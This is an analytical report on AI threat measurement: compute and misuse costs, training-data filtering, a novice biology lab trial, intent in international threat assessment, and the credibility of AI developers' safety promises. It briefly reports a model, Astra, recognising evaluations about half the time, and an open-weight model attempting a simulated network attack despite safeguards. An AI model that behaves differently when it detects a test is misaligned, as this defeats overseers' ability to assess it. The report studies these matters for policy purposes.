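The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters like keeping track of ideas. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $100,000 would rent about 550 of them for 60 hours, or one in every 20,000 of the chips operating in the United States.

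The case shows what finding an attack can cost, but it caused no harm because nobody had deployed HAWK and the discovery came early enough to prevent damage. That cost may not be typical. Anthropic described this attack and a similarly priced one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, as the strongest it had found, so another $100,000 might well produce a weaker result. Checking an attack can also take more work than discovering it. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the AES result and write it up. Criminals could check a working attack more easily, by simply trying it.

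Ordinary hacking can take even less compute. CAISI and its British counterpart had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, which two or three chips could handle in a day at the rate Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 (around 40 million tokens a day per H100e).

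Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, in part to keep the chips from terrorists. This seems unlikely to work against small-scale misuse. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, but small-scale misuse of AI may need only a few chips, which can be rented by the hour. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, which fits this threat much better, although it doesn't cover weights that a developer chooses to publish.

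### Similar compute, different danger

Developers can also change how dangerous a model is without changing its size. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
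| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro would have nearly the same FLOP count, but the released one failed 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the other. Even so, the filtering undid only 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement over K3. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports, and a model that understands software well enough to fix it will be fairly good at breaking it.

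Moonshot's modest stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, since filtering kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's model. But an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead, or train K3.1 Pro further on the filtered-out material. Filtering matters mainly when a model would otherwise be the most dangerous one available, and when other developers filter too.

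### What novices could do in a laboratory

Biological misuse has a physical stage that computing can't replace. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help inexperienced people with this stage. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that together model how a scientist would produce a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence. About half of the participants, chosen at random, got only ordinary internet access. The rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous questions.

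Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

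The trial is good evidence that access to AI models with strong scores on biology tests did not make a novice competent in the laboratory in 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The study also left out some of what a real attempt would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which most people would have serious difficulty obtaining, and they didn't test trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Above all, the models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say the results may be unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case.

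The participants had some of the most compute-intensive models, but a lack of practical skill still limited them. In a cyberattack, by contrast, the model can carry out the whole attack. The same increase in compute could therefore raise the danger of hacking long before it raised the danger of a biological attack by amateurs.

### Small biology models

Some specialized biology models took far less compute to train than a leading chatbot. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Any ranking of models by training compute would put it far below chatbots that are much less capable in genomics. As a precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals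 and plants when preparing the training data. Moonshot took the same kind of precaution with cyberattacks.

Such models predict or design biological sequences, which is only useful to people who know what to ask for and can make and test the results. They probably help experts more than novices, though that could change as general-purpose models learn to operate the specialized ones. In the novice trial, the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. Nobody has published a comparable trial of these tools, so how much they add to the danger is largely a guess, and knowing their training compute doesn't improve it.

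### Trading one threat for the other

Policies that reduce the strategic threat often increase the misuse threat, and vice versa. If a single lab has the best model, only its staff or someone who steals the model can misuse it, but the lab and its government gain great power over everyone else. If the lab publishes the weights, it no longer has exclusive use of the model's abilities, but it also has no way to keep the model from criminals.

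A simple calculation shows how the two change together. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model is equally powerful, and that each independently has a 1% chance of misusing it or letting it reach someone who will:

| Holders | HHI | Chance of at least one misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Almost 100% |

Going from one holder to five removes most of the concentration and adds four percentage points of misuse risk, while going from five to 50 reduces concentration only a little further and adds another 35 points. The 1% is invented, and real holders are neither equal nor independent, but the pattern is the same for any small probability. This supports Davidson and colleagues' recommendation to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders and have governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, since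 a few powerful parties can check one another without everyone having the model.

Wide access also helps defenders, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology freely if it favors defense and restrict it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the restricted group because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. In software, the same open-weight model could make browsers safer but put water systems at greater risk, because some systems are patched much faster than others. Chrome gets frequent updates, so a flaw that a defender finds today may be fixed within days, whereas power grids and water systems can run unpatched software for years.

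Publishing a model also increases misuse more than it reduces strategic threat. Anyone can download the weights, but the number of copies they can run depends on their chips. At Epoch AI's ratio, a published model gives a group with a dozen H200s about 180 workers and gives the United States up to 170 million.

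## Inferring what states intend

France has enough nuclear missiles to destroy every large British city, but Britain doesn't treat them as a threat because its government doesn't think France wants to use them that way. A measure of strategic threat from AI could include such judgments by giving more weight to the computing power of states that seem hostile, or it could leave them out and count every state's chips equally. Political scientists have argued over the same choice for armies and nuclear programs since the 1950s.

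### Capability times intent

Defense analysts often say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the saying to Singer's 1958 formula, which is more careful:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's version describes how threatening one state looks to another, which may differ from how dangerous it is. Since it multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, the perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. Singer hoped to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. The Cold War ended through a change in intent instead, as Greenhough notes, when the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent disappeared, although Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

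Suppose a third country applies the formula to AI. It takes the American and Chinese shares of the world's compute, 72% and 10%, as capabilities. It then gives each state an intent weight between 0 (no wish to harm us) and 1 (determined to). China ranks as the greater threat if

10 × Chinese weight > 72 × American weight

which means that China's weight has to be more than 7.2 times the American one.

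| American intent weight | China ranks higher if its weight is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.14 or more | Impossible |

The ranking therefore depends on whether the third country puts the American weight at 0.01 or 0.10, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle that.

Uncertainty about chips is much smaller than uncertainty about intent. Depending on how one counts smuggled and rented chips, the United States has between four and twelve times as much computing power as China, a threefold range. Suppose the third country thinks the American intent weight is between 0.02 and 0.10, and the Chinese one between 0.1 and 0.6. (These numbers are invented, but reasonable people disagree by at least this much.) China's weight could then be anywhere from equal to the American one to 30 times as high, a thirtyfold range. If the two kinds of error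 are independent, together they make the comparison uncertain by a factor of about 36, which a perfect count of the world's chips would reduce only to 30.

The formula also treats capability and intent as separate, though they often aren't. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, distinguishes expansionist states, which actively try to extend their power, from opportunistic ones, which would like more power but won't pursue it when they expect to lose too much by it. An opportunistic state might be harmless with 10% of the world's compute but dangerous with 50%. A fixed intent weight would understate the danger from such a state as its share grew.

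### What else makes a state threatening

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that a state looks more threatening the greater its aggregate power (its total resources), the closer it is, the more offensive power it has, and the more aggressive others believe its intentions to be. Walt used these four factors to explain whom states ally against. During the Cold War, Western Europe sided with the United States, the richer superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was nearer, had large tank armies in East Germany and seemed more aggressive. A theory based only on total resources would have predicted that Western Europe would side with the Soviet Union.

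A country's share of compute is a measure of aggregate power, and we can infer little from it about the other factors on Walt's list. Offensive power in AI would include trained hackers, and models that are better at breaking into systems than at protecting them. Proximity applies least well to AI, because a cyberattack from the other side of the world arrives in under a second. Distance would matter again if AI's main military use turned out to be in drones or ships.

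Walt's list comes without a formula, so two analysts who accept all of it can still rank the same states differently.

### The case for leaving intent out

John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states should assume the worst about one another, because they can't know one another's intentions and there is no world police force to protect them if they guess wrong. On this view, a state's capabilities are the only safe guide to what it might do, so a careful government judges other states by their weapons rather than their leaders' speeches.

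Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even leaders who are sincerely content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, who may have other values or see new opportunities. Developers have kept training frontier models on a leading chip for about four years after its release, the length of an American presidential term. If an analyst judges a data center harmless because of the government in power, that government may well leave office before the chips are out of date.

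Governments misread each other's intentions even when they try hard not to. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015) gives examples of errors in both directions. A State Department telegram of July 1972 reported that India had no current plans for nuclear weapons, but India tested a nuclear device two years later. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction. That judgment led to a war, but the weapons did not exist.

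Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, makes the most thorough case that such errors are unavoidable. Rosato finds that neither a state's domestic character, such as whether it is a democracy, nor its behavior, such as the treaties it signs, is a reliable guide to its aims, although some scholars rely on one or the other. Rosato's 2021 book extends the argument to periods that historians associate with trust, including the friendship between Britain and the United States that began around 1900, and finds that the governments still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the 2014 article, predicts that the two countries will keep strengthening their forces and alliances because neither can be confident that the other is peaceful.

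In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), four scholars replied to Rosato. Glaser and Kydd had both written books on how states can learn about each other's motives from their actions.

Rosato is probably right that no government can be sure of another's intentions, but a measure of threat doesn't require certainty. It requires only evidence that makes hostile intent more or less likely. Britain may well have mistrusted the United States in 1900, but it could tell the United States and Germany apart well enough to concentrate its fleet against Germany, which had the smaller economy. (Germany was also much closer, so Walt's list would explain the choice even without intent.)

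### What goes wrong without it

A ranking by compute alone would make the United States by far the main AI threat to Canada, Japan and Britain, and would imply that all three should side with China. No government reasons like this, so a measure that leaves out intent will either give absurd results or, more likely, lead its users to quietly drop allies from the list before counting. Dropping them is also a judgment about intent, since it gives allies' compute zero weight, but no one has asked the users to defend it.

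Assuming the worst can also create the danger it is meant to guard against. Jervis describes the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. He was right, but he overlooked that Britain could already threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

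Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The planners considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. The worst result was to be the only side without a railway, so they favored building. They never mentioned a fourth case, in which neither side built, though it would have been as safe as both building and much cheaper. People who argue for racing to build AI data centers often consider the same three cases and leave out the fourth.

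How much a state needs to worry about a rival's intent depends on whether it could survive misjudging it. After the Napoleonic Wars, according to Jervis, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbors and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure. Americans had a similar argument in about 1950 over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American lead was big enough for the country to withstand a Soviet success, while supporters predicted catastrophe. A country with at least four times its rival's compute ought to be able to wait, as Britain could. But if a rival with less compute could suddenly leap ahead, for example by automating AI research, the country is in Austria's position. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve will therefore also disagree about how long a country can safely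 assume that a rival means no harm.

### The numbers can be wrong too

Counts of capabilities can also be wrong, though people who prefer to rely on them sometimes assume they are reliable. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25.

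The 1960 figure looked like a count of missiles, but it was a forecast that depended on how fast the analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted to build. Yarhi-Milo found the same circular reasoning in later American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projected forces to infer Soviet intentions. The ranking that put the United Arab Emirates second in the world in AI compute probably involved a similar mistake, because it seems to have counted data centers that the country only intended to build.

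Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, lists errors about both capabilities and intentions before the world wars. In 1914 every participant expected a short war. In the late 1930s few people thought that Germany could defeat France quickly, and British analysts exaggerated both the power of bombing and the weakness of the German economy. Jervis thinks that judgments of intent before the Second World War were even worse, since those who wanted to appease Hitler misread him completely. The historian Ernest May thought that errors about capability were larger than errors about intent before the First World War. Jervis adds that historians may never be able to determine some states' intentions, even with all the records open, which makes it hard to count how often intentions were misjudged.

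*The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016), a guide for American officers on how to avoid exaggerating threats, reports that the Soviet Union had 3,322 nuclear warheads at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 and about 45,000 in 1986. The arsenal grew more than thirteenfold, and the Soviet Union never used it. Deterrence surely explains a lot of that restraint, so the restraint doesn't prove that Soviet leaders meant no harm. But anyone who judged the danger by counting warheads would have expected 1986 to be far more dangerous than 1962.

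### Cheap talk and costly signals

A measure of threat that counts intent cannot rely much on what states say they intend, because a peaceful state and a state planning an attack both have good reason to call themselves peaceful. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk because making them requires no sacrifice.

James Fearon's 1997 article on signaling described two ways a state can make itself more believable. It can sink costs by spending money or effort that it can't get back, as when it moves an army to a border. It can also tie its hands by arranging to face consequences if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters will remember.

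What makes a signal informative is that it costs one kind of state more than the other. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hostile:

- The state promises to be peaceful. Hostile and peaceful states would both do so, and the estimate stays at 50%.
- The state lets foreign inspectors into its data centers. If 60% of peaceful states would accept this but only 10% of hostile ones, the chance that it is hostile falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14%.
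- The state refuses. The chance rises to 90 ÷ (90 + 40), or about 69%.

A state's spending on data centers shows that it takes AI seriously, but not what it intends to use AI for. The United States and China are both investing huge sums in data centers, but a state would build them whether it wanted to cure cancer or dominate its neighbors. Intent is similarly hard to infer when judging AI companies' promises or applying export rules that depend on what a buyer plans to do with the chips.

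### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Costly-signal theory describes what a sensible observer should pay attention to. Yarhi-Milo studied what real observers paid attention to in three cases: British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and judgments of the Soviet Union by the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the Reagan administration from 1985 to 1988. She went through more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials, looking for when people changed their minds and what evidence they gave.

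In all three cases, the political leaders did not treat the adversary's military build-up as their main evidence of its long-term aims. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention Soviet weapons. But leaders didn't follow costly signals consistently either. Soviet intervention in Ethiopia convinced Brzezinski that Moscow had a grand design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw it as opportunism. Vance considered even the invasion of Afghanistan mainly defensive. The invasion did change Carter's mind, partly because he had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier and felt personally deceived.

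Personal impressions also mattered a great deal in the other cases. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their private meetings, while his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed the same Soviet concessions. Neville Chamberlain relied on private assurances that Hitler could easily give whatever he intended.

Intelligence agencies, by contrast, inferred intentions mostly from military forces. American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo attributes this largely to the agencies' expertise in weapons, which they spent most of their effort tracking. The former CIA director George Tenet admitted that his profession was far better at counting an adversary's weapons than at working out what its leaders planned to do with them.

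Predictions of war based on a state's military readiness can be badly wrong, but they aren't always. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939, 28 months earlier. Yet the British military attaché in Berlin, who also reasoned from German readiness, predicted in November 1938 that war would come in the autumn of 1939.

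Yarhi-Milo chose not to assess who was right, since that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. All the observers were democracies judging dictatorships, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese leaders and agencies differ in the same way. The British case is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the military chiefs rarely discussed German aims.

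### Nuclear programs as a parallel

Nuclear technology, like AI compute, has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. In a 2015 conference paper, Fuhrmann tested which signals of a country's nuclear intentions other states respond to. He studied 31 countries that were able to make bomb material at some point between 1941 and 2000, leaving out the years after a country had openly tested a bomb. He paired each country with its neighbors and with the major powers, and checked in which years the other state started a military dispute with it. He reasoned that if a signal persuades other states that a program is peaceful, it should make disputes less common.

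| | Difference in disputes before adjustment | After adjusting for other factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader promises to build a bomb | About twice as common | No clear effect |
| State joins the Nonproliferation Treaty | About 40% less common | No clear effect |
| State invests heavily in nuclear power | Nearly 30% less common | No clear effect |
| Leader is a former rebel | Three times as common | 67% more common |

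The other factors included distance, trade, past conflict, and each side's power and form of government. Fuhrmann concludes that states judge intentions more by who the leader is than by costly signals. People think of former rebels as aggressive and willing to take risks, and he cites research that found they often are.

The finding about signals is weaker than it sounds. The standard errors in the main analysis imply that joining the treaty could have cut the odds of a dispute by up to 45% or raised them by up to 60%. That range includes the 40% reduction in the raw data, so the test was too imprecise to show whether the signals have an effect. Most disputes also have little to do with nuclear programs. When Fuhrmann looked only at attacks on nuclear sites, or serious plans for them, he had 40 cases, and his coding rules excluded more than half of them from the first version of the analysis.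 The rebel effect became statistically significant only when he relaxed the rules to bring some of them back.

Nuclear power still suggests a possible test for AI. Enriching uranium at home makes commercial sense only for a country with many reactors, so a country that enriches a lot and has few reactors looks suspicious. Similarly, a state with enormous data centers and few AI customers would look suspicious. But a hostile state could pass this test more easily than the nuclear one, because a reactor doesn't turn into a bomb, while chips that serve customers could be searching a rival's software for weaknesses soon after a government ordered it.

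### Power, identity and regime type

*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States that tested how power and identity affect perceived threat. People felt more threatened when their side was militarily weaker and less threatened when they shared an identity with the other side. A shared identity also made them more willing to cooperate on economic policy. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended on identity. Multiplying capability by something like intent, as Singer did, fits that pattern better than adding the two.

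The result for power may not hold generally. In later survey experiments in China and the United States, people who imagined leading a strong country saw a neighbor with a nuclear weapons program as more threatening than did people who imagined leading a weak one. One explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition. If that is right, a large lead in compute might not reassure the leading country's government.

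In *Power, proximity, and democracy*, Markowitz and Fariss (2018) turned ideas like Walt's into an index of how much competition each country faces in each year. They combined the economic power of every other state with its distance and the compatibility of its interests, which they judged by whether it was democratic. A country surrounded by rich dictatorships scores much higher than one surrounded by rich democracies. They found that the index helps to explain how many tons of warships countries maintain.

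This is decent evidence that governments respond to something like weighted power, since warships are expensive and few countries build a large fleet for show. It doesn't settle whether weighting improves the prediction, because the index includes economic power, and a rich country's rivals might build navies in response to its wealth alone. Settling that requires testing how much distance and democracy add. Naval tonnage also reflects how worried a government was, not whether it had good reason to be.

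Form of government does seem to affect conflict itself. In Fuhrmann's data, a democracy was much more likely to start a dispute with a nuclear-capable dictatorship than with a nuclear-capable democracy, and the difference was about 5.5 times as large as the effect of a former rebel. An AI index that used regime type this way would rate American chips as nearly harmless to Japan and threatening to China, which is roughly how the two governments treat them. It would need to give distance much less weight than the naval index does.

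### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The two largest holders of compute have both published their aims. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

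China's State Council said in its 2017 AI plan that the country should become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their intended uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China's statements to foreign audiences are milder. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China issued three days after the American plan, presents AI as a potential public good for all countries. In its 2019 defense white paper, China promises never to seek hegemony but also predicts that war will become more "intelligent".

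A third country would be mistaken to take all this literally, which would mean giving the United States the higher intent weight as well as 7.2 times the compute, and no longer worrying about China. A Chinese government that fully intended to dominate its neighbors would still promise never to seek hegemony. An admission of ambition ought to be more informative than such a denial, but Fuhrmann argues for taking admissions seriously because they invite sanctions or attack, and nobody is in a position to punish the United States for wanting to dominate AI. "Dominance" could also mean anything from selling the most software to coercing other states.

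Some questions from Stigler's checklist are useful for reading both sets of documents: whether leaders are posturing for an audience at home, whether a statement has been mistranslated, and whether the other state is acting out of fear. When Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats in 1956, "We will bury you", he may have been speaking mainly to his colleagues in the Soviet leadership. An American plan that promises dominance is also addressed to American voters and companies.

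Officials who write such documents may not notice how the wording sounds abroad. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders know how hard it is to read others but generally believe that their own intentions are clear, especially when they are not planning to expand. In 1907 and 1908, for example, Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese, but British officials decided that Roosevelt needed restraining instead.

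Few American or Chinese actions so far qualify as costly signals of peaceful intent. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but nobody can check whether they do. China lets its companies publish the weights of very capable models, which should set back a state that wanted exclusive control of AI. But the companies have commercial reasons to publish, and the government could stop them whenever a model seemed too valuable to share. Opening data centers to inspectors would be far more convincing, but neither government has offered to.

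In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought that China's military probably plans to use language models for deception and network attacks. The first judgment closely matches a goal China announced in 2017, with the same target date, so the high confidence is not surprising. But it gives little indication of how China would use that influence, which is the most important question for a threat assessment.

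If the agencies fill that gap by reasoning from capabilities, as they did in Yarhi-Milo's cases, errors in counting chips will have a larger effect on the estimated threat. Including smuggled and rented chips roughly doubles the estimate of China's compute. An agency that used the higher figure might also judge China more ambitious, because China would seem to have gone to more trouble to get chips. If estimated intent rose in proportion to the count, Singer's formula would multiply a doubled capability by a doubled intent, and the estimated threat would be four times as large.

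## Whether AI developers' stated intentions can be relied on

Governments reveal little about what they would do with AI chips, but the companies that run most of the chips publish mission statements, rules for customers, promises to governments and long documents about safety. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that a company's incentives may differ from those of its home country. Analysts therefore have to judge how far to trust companies such as OpenAI or Meta separately from how far to trust the US government.

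### The price of a broken promise

A company risks little by breaking its mission statement, because it is hard to tell when it has done so. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity, and it could describe nearly any product as a step toward that. Its 2018 charter makes a more definite promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify. A promise by Anthropic's chief executive also depends on the company's own judgment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but nobody outside the company can check what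 it believes.

Use policies list what customers may not do with a model. A company can quickly rewrite one, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it removed a blanket ban on military uses. But keeping one can be expensive. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's models. Because Anthropic put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, its refusal is much better evidence of what it wants than the policy was.

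Voluntary commitments to governments at least give outsiders something to look for. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, describes the commitments that seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* points out that the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through, so the main consequence of breaking a commitment was embarrassment if somebody noticed.

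Companies later promised to write safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are more specific than the other documents, but the developer usually chooses the tests and judges the results, and it can amend the framework if it doesn't want to do what the results would require.

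### Signals that cost something

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* defines these signals as pledges whose makers will lose political standing, reputation or money if they back down. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, the full report covers installment costs, which a company keeps incurring while it honors its pledge (by letting in auditors every year, for example), and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can partly recover. Making a model easier to interpret might carry a reducible cost, since it could also make the model a better product.

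One of the report's three case studies compares OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long document describing the model's risks and the months OpenAI had spent testing and reducing them. That work was costly, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it was overlooked as a signal of OpenAI's intentions because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back until rivals had similar products. It gave up the chance to be first, which a company that cared only about winning would be very unlikely to do.

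Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her about the criticism. The board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive had been OpenAI's most important constraint on itself, and it failed the first time the board used it.

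Anthropic once held back to avoid speeding up the AI race but now often leads it. It has made at least one similar sacrifice since. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of the company, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

### Scoring companies against their promises

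In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the White House's eight voluntary commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 54% in the version published with the AAAI, an AI research society, and 52% in an earlier version. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

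The scores mostly measure how much companies let outsiders check their security. Because the rubric is based on public disclosures, a company that keeps excellent security private can get a zero, just like a company with poor security. Companies have decent reasons not to publish details of their security.

The AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to build ever more powerful AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable AI. The table lists the overall grades of five developers alongside Epoch AI's estimates of the compute they were using in the same month.

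| Developer | Million H100e | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | C |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.00 | D |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | D |

The three developers with the most compute also had the best grades, so weighting compute by conduct would narrow the gap between them and the other two, though the grades can't be used to calculate by how much. SpaceXAI would count as a greater threat than OpenAI only if each of its chips were more than 2.8 times as dangerous, and the difference between a D and a C+ can't be converted into a ratio.

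### Promises that companies took back

Google's pledge on weapons is a difficult case for the theory of costly signals, because keeping it had cost the company something. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the Pentagon contract lapse. Later that year it also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

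Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and senior executive James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google's sacrifices in 2018 may well have reflected sincere intentions at the time, but they were not a reliable guide to its policy in 2025.

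In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites the clause as a sign that no company wants to slow down first. Rodriguez does credit OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But the researchers who tested Astra then told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether it was safe, because it recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and OpenAI released it anyway.

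Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all justified these changes by pointing to what competitors were doing or might do. They may be sincere, but this reasoning implies that promises are most likely to fail in a close race, when they matter most. It also means that the developers' intentions depend on one another. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of abandoning an important safeguard on its own initiative. If they decide independently, the chance that all five abandon it is 1 in 100,000. If the other four always follow whichever developer abandons it first, the chance is 41%.

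### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as people intend. In an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

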